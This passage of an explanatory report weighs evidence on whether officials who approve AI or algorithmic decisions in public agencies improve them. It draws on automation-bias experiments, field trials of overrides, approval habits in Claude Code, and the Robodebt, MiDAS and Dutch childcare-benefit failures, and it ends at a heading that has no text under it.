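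Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

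In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who guessed first still tended to revise their guesses to match what a language model told them. Showing them arguments as well did not improve their accuracy overall, but it seemed to help when the model's guess was wrong.

Rosa's city could ask its officials to decide before seeing the AI's answer, but only on the waiver. If an official's answer differed from the AI's, a second official who had seen neither answer could decide. This would cost more than having an official approve a draft, but it would leave a record that Rosa could use in an appeal.

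*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested the effects of training and two-person crews in a simulated cockpit. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions from the computer, but it did not help them notice problems the computer had failed to mention. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, which is discouraging for an agency that hopes to improve approval by adding a second signature.

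A more recent trial tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it didn't eliminate it.

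Holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions may work better. In another cockpit simulation, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who expected to justify either one made fewer errors when using the computer. A city that judges its officials on how many drafts they clear gives them a reason to check each draft less carefully.

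Explanations from the AI made no difference to how much the Dutch police officers trusted its recommendations, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from adding them. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers exact quotations from the rules so that they can verify the AI's answer, and are studying whether this improves accuracy. They warn that caseworkers need time and motivation to check the quotations. In their trial, 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check.

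The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override the AI and data about their own performance and possible biases. Both are reasonable ideas, but the hiring and lending experiment did not test them.

Another approach is to stop asking people to review cases they are unlikely to improve. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when the AI was confident, and gave its assessment too little weight. The paper concludes that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest, with the AI's assessment visible. This policy resembles the selective review that made economic sense for Rosa's city, except that the cases are chosen by the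 AI's own confidence.

### What the public finds fair

Citizens may want a human decision even if it is less accurate. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain to judge invented systems for processing visas and parking permits. They randomly varied each system's features, including its accuracy, its cost, how much a person was involved and whether applicants could appeal.

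More human involvement generally made people more willing to accept a system, but had less effect on whether they thought it fair. For parking permits, people preferred limited human input to wide discretion for officials. Greater accuracy and a right of appeal increased both acceptance and perceived fairness. Human involvement did little to make up for faults such as inaccuracy.

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, showed Americans descriptions of public decisions made by people or by algorithms. Participants thought an algorithm was more legitimate if a person oversaw it, especially for important matters such as parole, policing and healthcare. This was true even if the decisions were likely to contain significant errors.

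That result supports keeping a person involved if the aim is public consent, but it should worry anyone who wants to protect claimants. It fits Green's argument that oversight can make a bad system acceptable. People who hear that an official approves every claim probably imagine someone reading the file. A better survey would tell half the respondents that the official has two and a half minutes and approves 99% of drafts, and compare the two groups' answers.

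Being heard may account for some of the preference for human decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. The preference also seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on dignity. If so, part of it could change as those beliefs change.

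Whether a decision goes in a person's favour can affect how fair they think it is more than how it was made. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told online workers about an algorithm that decided who would receive a valuable qualification on their platform. The workers rated the algorithm as fairer if it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of telling them it was heavily biased against some groups.

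In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Martin and Waldman found something similar for decisions by companies. Good outcomes made an algorithm seem more legitimate, while notices and impact assessments generally did not. A right of appeal helped when the outcome was bad. This suggests that an appeal people can actually use may do more to build trust among those Rosa's city refuses than a signature they never see.

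It also means that satisfaction figures can mislead. Suppose 90% of people who receive an award call the process fair, and 30% of those refused do, whether an official or an AI decides. If officials approve 60% of claims, 66% of claimants will call the process fair. If an AI approves 80%, the figure rises to 78%, even though people with the same outcome rate the AI and officials equally. The city should compare ratings from people who received the same outcome.

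These surveys mostly ask people to imagine a decision. Someone who has just lost 120 a month may care less, or much more, about the procedure than a respondent reading about it.

### Months of routine approval

The experiments on reviewers are short. At the median speed, the Los Angeles caseworkers needed about half an hour for their 45 questions, and the hiring and lending professionals made 12 choices. The researchers also had to include far more errors than a good AI would make. If an AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, about four out of five people who review 45 drafts will encounter no errors, and researchers would need about 20,000 reviews to observe 100 errors.

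An official who approves 20 such drafts a day gets a wrong one about every ten working days. If the official misses the error, nothing may happen until the claimant appeals, so the AI will seem more reliable than it is. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience with a good system could make officials more deferential. But an official who catches one shocking mistake in the first month might check everything more carefully for the rest of the year. A half-hour experiment can't show which reaction is more common or how long it lasts.

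Trust does not always grow with use. A version of the caseworkers' chatbot also went through a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers, who were free to ignore it, tended to use it less as time went on. An official whose whole queue consists of AI drafts can't stop using the AI, and can only choose how carefully to read the drafts. To find out how carefully officials read over time, an agency could plant the same number of errors in the queue every month and see whether they catch as many in the eighth month as in the first.

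## Field studies of AI advice and automation in public agencies

Some agencies have let researchers observe how officials use a computer's advice over months of ordinary work, and a few have randomly varied what the software does. Most of the software studied makes predictions or schedules and predates today's language models, so these studies are better evidence about officials than about current AI.

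### Who gets which case

The trial that comes closest to comparing advice with automation took place at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, in the second half of 2023. Its analysts prepare charges and fines against firms that inspectors have reported. A case expires nine months after the agency notifies the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders had always assigned cases to analysts. OEFA had hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a large backlog, and it wanted to see whether software could assign the cases better.

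Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested two uses of the software on 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The software drew up a list of cases for every analyst. Lists covering 833 cases went to 56 analysts chosen at random. The organisers erased the lists of the other 39, and managers shared out those 572 cases as they saw fit. The software also calculated a suggested completion date for every case, which analysts saw for a random selection of cases in both groups. Because of this design, the trial can measure separately the effects of taking case assignment away from managers and of showing analysts a suggested date.

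By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the software assigned, or about 40% overall. After adjusting for case type and the analysts' backgrounds, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that automatic assignment reduced timely completion by about 5 percentage points and that a suggested date raised it by about 4. Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for automatic assignment ranges from roughly no effect to a 10-point reduction, and a test suited to the small number of analysts gives p = 0.07.

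The dates raised completion by about 5 points on the lists managers still controlled and by less than 1 point on the software's lists, although a gap of that size could easily be chance. Some of the gain may have come from analysts putting dated cases ahead of undated ones. Fines, appeal rates and the results of appeals did not differ detectably between the groups. But a case has to be finished before it can lead to a fine, so this is evidence only that the quality of finished cases did not fall sharply.

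Managers seem to have done better because they knew their staff. On their lists, cases given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to their colleagues, compared with a difference of 3 points on the software's lists. Most of the loss in completion came from complex cases, though this estimate is weaker in other analyses. The software put urgent cases first and spread the work evenly, but it had no measure of skill, and OEFA had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program.

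Better software could remove part of the managers' advantage by using each analyst's years of experience, which OEFA's personnel records contain. It would be harder to record who writes well or stays reliable under pressure, which managers learn by working with analysts every day.

Ferreira and Cermeño León limit their conclusions to this program during six months of unusually heavy work. They also note that the managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have improved their choices. The tool was optimisation software, not generative AI, and it assigned work but did not decide any firm's case. The trial did not test the proposing stage, in which managers would have received the software's lists and could have changed them, so it doesn't show whether that would have done better than either managers or software alone.

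### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing officials with an algorithm is harder when the decisions are about people. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers can often see an outcome only for the option an official chose, and officials do not choose at random. They call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a judge jails 100 defendants whom an algorithm would release, and releases another 100 whom it would jail. If 30 of those released commit a crime, researchers can count them. But they can't count how many of the 100 in jail would have committed a crime if released. The court's records therefore contain evidence of when the judge was too lenient, but not of when the judge was too harsh.

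Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way round this problem that works if cases reach officials more or less at random. Suppose an employment office looks only at the jobseekers whom its algorithm would leave to look for work alone. Some caseworkers leave 80% of them alone and send the rest on programmes, and 60% of those left alone find work. Stricter colleagues leave 90% alone, and 57% of those find work, because the extra people have poorer prospects. If this trend continues in a straight line, a caseworker who left everybody alone would see 54% find work, which is an estimate of what would have happened if the office had followed the algorithm. The estimate depends on the straight-line assumption, and there may be no caseworker near 100% to check it against.

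*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, examines whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Researchers can answer this narrower question without knowing who deserved a place, but the answer doesn't show whether following the score was right.

Selective labels are less of a problem for benefit claims than for bail, because the correct award usually depends on facts that already exist. A panel could find out where Rosa's brother was sleeping whether or not an official had believed her. But the problem would return if a city judged its officials by appeals. An official who raises draft awards from 380 to 500 will almost never face an appeal, even when the increase is wrong, while one who cuts them from 500 to 380 will face many.

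### Judges who override risk scores

According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, Angelova and colleagues applied their method to bail decisions in one American city, using data that begin in October 2016. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of them made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The study first circulated in 2023, and the *Review of Economic Studies* printed it in July 2026. Older evidence on bail mainly compared algorithms with judges as a group, and this study adds the important finding that a minority of judges do know something useful.

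The successful judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes how researchers looked for that information by collecting extra details from case reports, such as homelessness, an address in another state, aggravating circumstances and the advice of a pretrial officer. A model that had these details was better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the other judges, who apparently had the same facts but did not use them well.

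Some overrides may reflect prejudice. According to the review, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Judges may have lawful reasons to consider someone's youth or job, but not race. An agency that counts only how often its officials override the algorithm can't tell lawful overrides from prejudiced ones.

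An explicit recommendation can also affect officials in ways that a prediction alone does not. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judges because they could share the blame.

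Officials in Rosa's city could feel the same pressure. An official who pays 500 after the AI has proposed 380 will have to explain the decision if an auditor later finds that the brother had moved in for good, while one who approves 380 can point to the AI's draft. This is another reason to have officials decide on the waiver before they see a proposed amount.

### Swedish caseworkers and their reasons

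Sweden's public employment service provides a larger test in an ordinary welfare office. Its algorithm predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search alone and that others join a programme that may offer coaching or training. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, talks to the jobseeker, and then decides. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 such decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot and could not choose their caseworker, so they were assigned to caseworkers almost at random.

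The agency put the algorithm's accuracy at only 68%, compared with 57% for random classification, and replaced it with an updated version in April 2023. Even so, only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at withholding help from people who would find work without it. Caseworkers overrode its recommendation in about 13.5% of cases. Rambjer estimates that this average level of overriding cut full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After a year, the estimated effect on employment was smaller and could have been zero, but jobseekers' total earnings over that year were still about 3% lower.

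These figures don't prove that the caseworkers were bad at predicting. The agency wanted both to help the people most at risk of long unemployment and to raise employment overall, but the people most at risk may not gain the most from a programme. A caseworker could therefore improve on the recommendations of even an algorithm that predicted risk perfectly. However, Rambjer found that the overrides served neither aim well on average.

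The Swedish data are especially useful because caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation of job-search assistance. The table covers people whom caseworkers left to search alone despite such a recommendation. For comparison, Rambjer estimates that 55.6% of all jobseekers would have found full-time work within six months if left to search alone.

| Caseworker's reason | People | Share who found full-time work within six months |
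|---|---|---|
| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | About 79% |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | About 62% |
| Already getting help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | About 39% |
| Ineligible because of a seat on a company board | 448 | About 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | About 24% |

Caseworkers did best when they had learned a definite fact that the algorithm lacked, such as a job offer. They also did fairly well when they simply thought that someone had good prospects. The people who declined help fared worst, and caseworkers who accepted their refusal may have left out those who needed the programme most.

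But employment is the wrong measure for some of these overrides. If the rules exclude a company director from the programme, the caseworker was right to reject the recommendation, even if the director stayed unemployed for a year. Likewise, if a draft in Rosa's city applied a rule that did not cover her, an official would be right to reject it, whatever happened to her rent afterwards.

The caseworkers also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. This made access fairer, but employment among Swedish-born jobseekers then fell, and employment among immigrants did not change.

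The caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm overrode it less often than the others but had similar pay and time in the job. An agency may therefore gain little by letting only senior staff override the algorithm.

### Two tax experiments in Senegal

Researchers in Senegal have found that officials did better than an algorithm at one tax task and much worse at another. In the first experiment, tax inspectors selected half of a year's audits, and the other half were selected using a simple risk score. According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, inspectors received the three main reasons for each selection made with the score. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected by the algorithm, and that these audits detected 47% less evasion,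 were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89% when they first released the 2025 paper, and later revised it to 47%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper. That is a reason to trust the arithmetic, but the 47% is still best treated as a rough figure. Inspectors may also have put less effort into audits they had not chosen, which could explain some of the shortfall.

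In the second experiment, the government needed to value more than 41,600 properties in Dakar for tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods to one of two methods. In half, officials valued each property by their own judgement. In the other half, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite images and features that the officials recorded. The researchers also calculated the values a second algorithm would have produced without any information from officials, and compared all the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

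The algorithm that used officials' information reduced the average error by 45%, and the one without it by 56%. Officials undervalued expensive homes, so owners in the top fifth faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, when the tax code implied 8.6%. Differences between officials explained about a third of the variation in errors. In a separate exercise with photographs, officials gave the same house a 31% lower value if they were told that the owner was retired. They also undervalued expensive homes in this exercise, where they had no opportunity to take bribes, so Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the undervaluation more to a lack of knowledge than to corruption.

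The algorithm with officials' help did worse partly because officials introduced errors when entering details about the properties, even though nobody overrode anything. The same could happen in a benefit office whenever an AI depends on what a hurried official types in.

The two experiments differ in whether anyone knew the right answers beforehand. For the property tax, professionals had valued 4,916 homes, and the researchers could fit the algorithms to those values. Nobody had a reliable record of which firms evaded tax, so the audit score had to rely on general warning signs. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have helped only moderately. The tax inspectors were also highly skilled, while the officials who valued homes knew little about property prices.

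Even in Dakar, officials overvalued properties in the cheapest fifth less often than the algorithm did. Their valuations were closer to the algorithm's when they had met the owner or the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing cheap homes should let officials value the cheapest fifth and use the algorithm for the rest. In Rosa's city, calculating income resembles valuing property in Dakar, with thousands of checked answers to learn from, while deciding whether a brother's stay is temporary is more like choosing a firm to audit.

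### Child protection, from risk scores to language models

Staff who screen reports of child abuse have sometimes been good at spotting a computer's mistakes. *A case for humans-in-the-loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American hotline where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *How child welfare workers reduce racial disparities in algorithmic decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9 percentage points when staff made the decisions, and would have been 20 if the algorithm alone had been followed. The results on accuracy were mixed.

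Later work is also fairly favourable. Rambjer cites Grimon and Mills (2025) as evidence that people and an algorithm together improved results in social services. But *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) notes that some child-welfare workers change the information they enter to get a better score. A log would then record that the worker agreed with the computer after in effect overriding it.

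Moon and colleagues tested language models on the records of a large Canadian child welfare agency. They used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by theme, and Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters that could run on local computers to keep the records private. The agency worried that some families stayed under supervision for too long, so the researchers used Llama to identify whether each caseworker's note showed work towards an activity in the family's plan, such as attending a parenting course. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes, from 100 families, by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

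| Length of case | Agreement between Llama and the researcher | Irrelevant notes that Llama wrongly marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 38% |

Llama was least reliable on the longer cases, which were the ones the agency most wanted to understand. If a plan used words like "safety" or "support", Llama often counted any mention of them as progress. It also missed some hospital acronyms and mental-health terms. In the longest cases, a new crisis such as a parent's arrest could make the plan out of date, so progress against it was no longer a good measure of the family's situation.

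A larger, newer model would probably correct many of these errors, since Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, but other disagreements would remain. One family's plan was for the parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating instead. The researchers' colleagues at the agency saw reasons both for and against counting this as progress. The agency would have to decide what counts as progress before a better model could resolve that disagreement.

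The agency did not use Llama to make or propose decisions, and the study did not measure whether caseworkers would catch the model's mistakes. But the study gives an idea of what they would need to catch, such as a summary that reports progress where there was none. That mistake could lead a busy official to close a case while a child was still in danger.

### How approval habits change with use

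The most detailed records of people approving an AI's actions come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs, used to ask the user by default to approve each action, such as changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests and says that manual review "can become habitual". Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show how many bad ones people let through.

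New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News's report on Anthropic's autonomy study. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

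Greater trust is only one possible explanation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that people may be changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike the tool also stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are not typical of those who start. Someone who no longer approves each action has to interrupt to stop one, which could by itself raise the number of interruptions.

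Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. Auto mode replaces manual approval with automated checks, and Anthropic says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. This is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be, because Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures.

Software users resemble officials in some ways. They make many small approvals while trying to finish something else, and Anthropic reports that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But a developer who approves a bad change often finds out within minutes, when the program stops working, and can usually restore the old version, whereas an official who approves a bad award may never find out, and Rosa loses the money. Officials also can't switch off approval when it becomes tedious, and if they approve cases without reading them,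 the log will look the same as if they had reviewed every one.

The figures may therefore reflect how quickly people tire of approving small steps more than how officials would treat complete decisions. There is little evidence on officials, partly because agents are still rare outside software, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes. No public agency appears to have published records of how its officials' approvals change from month to month.

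How often officials follow an algorithm's recommendations may change quickly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often under public scrutiny did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions. An agency that measured its staff's approval rate for AI proposals only in the weeks before an election could get a very misleading figure.

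### When an override adds information

A little arithmetic explains why overrides so often make things worse. Suppose each case has one right and one wrong answer, the AI is right with probability a, and an official is right with probability h. If their mistakes are independent, the official is right in this share of the cases where they disagree:

q = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

If an AI is right 98% of the time and an official is right 90% of the time, only about 16% of the official's overrides would be correct if the official overrode the AI every time they disagreed. More than half would be correct only if the official were more accurate than the AI on that kind of case.

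Suppose the official telephones Rosa and learns when her brother is moving out, and that officials with this knowledge are right 99.9% of the time. Then q rises to about 95%. The improvement comes entirely from a fact that the AI lacks. Swedish caseworkers who had heard about a job offer were in the same position, and so perhaps were Peruvian managers who knew which analysts could handle a complex case. An official who reads only the AI's summary usually has no such extra information.

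Some errors also do more harm than others. Let L be the loss that a correct override prevents and M the loss that a wrong one causes, as in the earlier calculation of whether review is worth its cost. Ignoring staff time, overriding pays when

q > M / (L + M)

If an award that is too low does five times as much harm as one that is too high, an official should raise an award whenever the chance of being right is above one in six, but cut one only when that chance is above five in six. Using the same threshold for both kinds of override would make it too hard to raise awards and too easy to cut them.

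Rosa's city could ask officials to record why they reject a draft, as the Swedish agency did, and whether they learned something new or read the same facts differently. A panel that hasn't seen the draft or the official's decision could then re-examine a sample of cases for each reason. If officials were right in 45 of 50 overrides that followed a telephone call, but in only 10 of 50 based on a general suspicion about temporary guests, the city should encourage the calls and require a second opinion before anyone acts on the suspicion. Where the rule gives the official a choice, there may be no single right answer, so the panel should ask whether the reason was lawful.

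The city would also have to sample the drafts that officials approved. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If officials behave the same way, the worst drafts will be among those they approved, and a log of overrides will not include them.

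## Inquiries into automated decisions that failed, and systems that worked

Researchers can do field studies only where an agency lets them in. For the worst failures, the best evidence comes from courts and public inquiries, which can compel officials to hand over emails and legal advice. Officials did very different amounts of the work in three large failures, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, so comparing them helps show whether having an official approve each case would have prevented the harm.

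### Robodebt

Australia bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the incomes people had declared with annual figures from the tax office, and its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if questions remained, ask employers for pay records. In 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department began treating the tax office's figure as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview in which a Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, explained this change.

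The system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefit. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200, she appears to owe 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty.

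Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four versions of the scheme. Staff ran the first by hand, but still relied on the tax figure when someone did not reply. The online version had reached only about 1,000 people when, in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilots, in which only about 40% of people had made contact. Because the department averaged the tax figure when people did not reply, it had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had such debts.

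The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online version calculated and notified debts, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). It also called removing people a key factor in the harm (Information Age, 2023). But the manual version shows that human approval alone would not have been enough. An official who checked only whether the software had correctly divided A$26,000 by 26 would have approved the student's debt.

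The old reviews would probably have caught the mistake because officers looked for more evidence. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* quotes the department as saying that it used to ask employers for records, sometimes even when the person had supplied some. If each review takes three hours, 20,000 reviews a year would need about 36 full-time officials, and 20,000 a week would need about 1,900. The department could not have paid for that many and kept the savings it had promised, so a requirement to investigate every case would have forced it to run a much smaller scheme.

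### Four years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that no new legislation was needed. In February 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of her department about how dramatically the calculation of debts had changed (The Mandarin, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Another officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, alleges in a lawsuit that she also objected to averaging and that the agency mistreated her for speaking out (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

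The outside checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Officials had given him a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside several debts because averaging could not prove them. The department recalculated those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising* (2019), the Ombudsman was satisfied with how the department had redesigned its processes. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, after its Solicitor-General advised that the method could not establish a debt without further evidence.

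According to the Royal Commission, it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response* (2023) show 220,439 reviews before then and 928,751 afterwards. If ministers had acted on the warnings then, they would have prevented about four-fifths of the reviews.

The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government announced refunds in 2020 and paid a settlement of A$112 million after a court approved it in 2021. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after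 the scheme stopped averaging income. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. Both officials had shaped or defended the scheme as a whole, so having an official sign off each debt would not have exposed their conduct.

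### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began automating its fraud decisions in October 2013. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated ten days of silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. It also allegedly spread wages over weeks in which people had not worked, much as Robodebt did.

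The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that automatically imposing large fines had made matters worse (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, 2024). Because MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, it accused some people over benefits they had received as far back as 2007. According to the state's first review, 93% of the findings that no person had checked were wrong (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*).

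A fuller count, which Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, helps to show what human involvement achieved.

| How the agency reached its fraud finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Cases with some human involvement had an error rate about half as high, but nearly half of those accusations were still false. If people had taken part in every case with the same error rate, the agency would have made about 28,000 false findings instead of 44,000. The comparison is rough, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have handled the clearer ones. "Some involvement" may also have meant much less than a full investigation. Still, a 44% error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud,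 and the fact that officials looked at a system's findings seems a poor defense of it.

The agency stopped making these findings by software alone in August 2015, after 22 months. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state did not settle until 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people share the US$20 million settlement, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). A 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court had reduced the number eligible (State of Michigan, 2022). An earlier settlement allowed many others to have their findings reversed and their money refunded, but a refund does not make up for a bankruptcy or a lost home.

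### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, it introduced a model that scored applications for their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials could see that a family had a high score but not the reasons for it.

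A separate team of officials investigated childminding agencies suspected of fraud and stopped payments to the parents who used them. When the authority found a mistake in a family's claim, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. For example, suppose a parent had received €12,000 and was supposed to contribute €1,200 of her own money. If she could prove payment of only €1,000, a shortfall of €200, she might have to repay all €12,000.

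In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. One of the authority's legal advisers wrote a memo that year concluding that it had acted unlawfully towards parents in a fraud investigation and should compensate them, but her superiors set the memo aside. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these families, and the government resigned a month later.

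By 2025, the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom had lost their benefits more than ten years earlier. Each receives at least €30,000, which comes to €1.2 billion before any payment for larger losses.

The Dutch affair is the hardest of the three for supporters of human approval to explain, because officials read the files, stopped the payments and applied the all-or-nothing rule. They worked under a policy that treated small mistakes as possible fraud, and a high score with no explanation made them more suspicious without giving them any facts to check. The case also counts against automation, because the model sent a disproportionate number of families without Dutch citizenship into this process, and software applying the same rule in the officials' place would have given parents the same debts faster.

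### Which faults approval can catch

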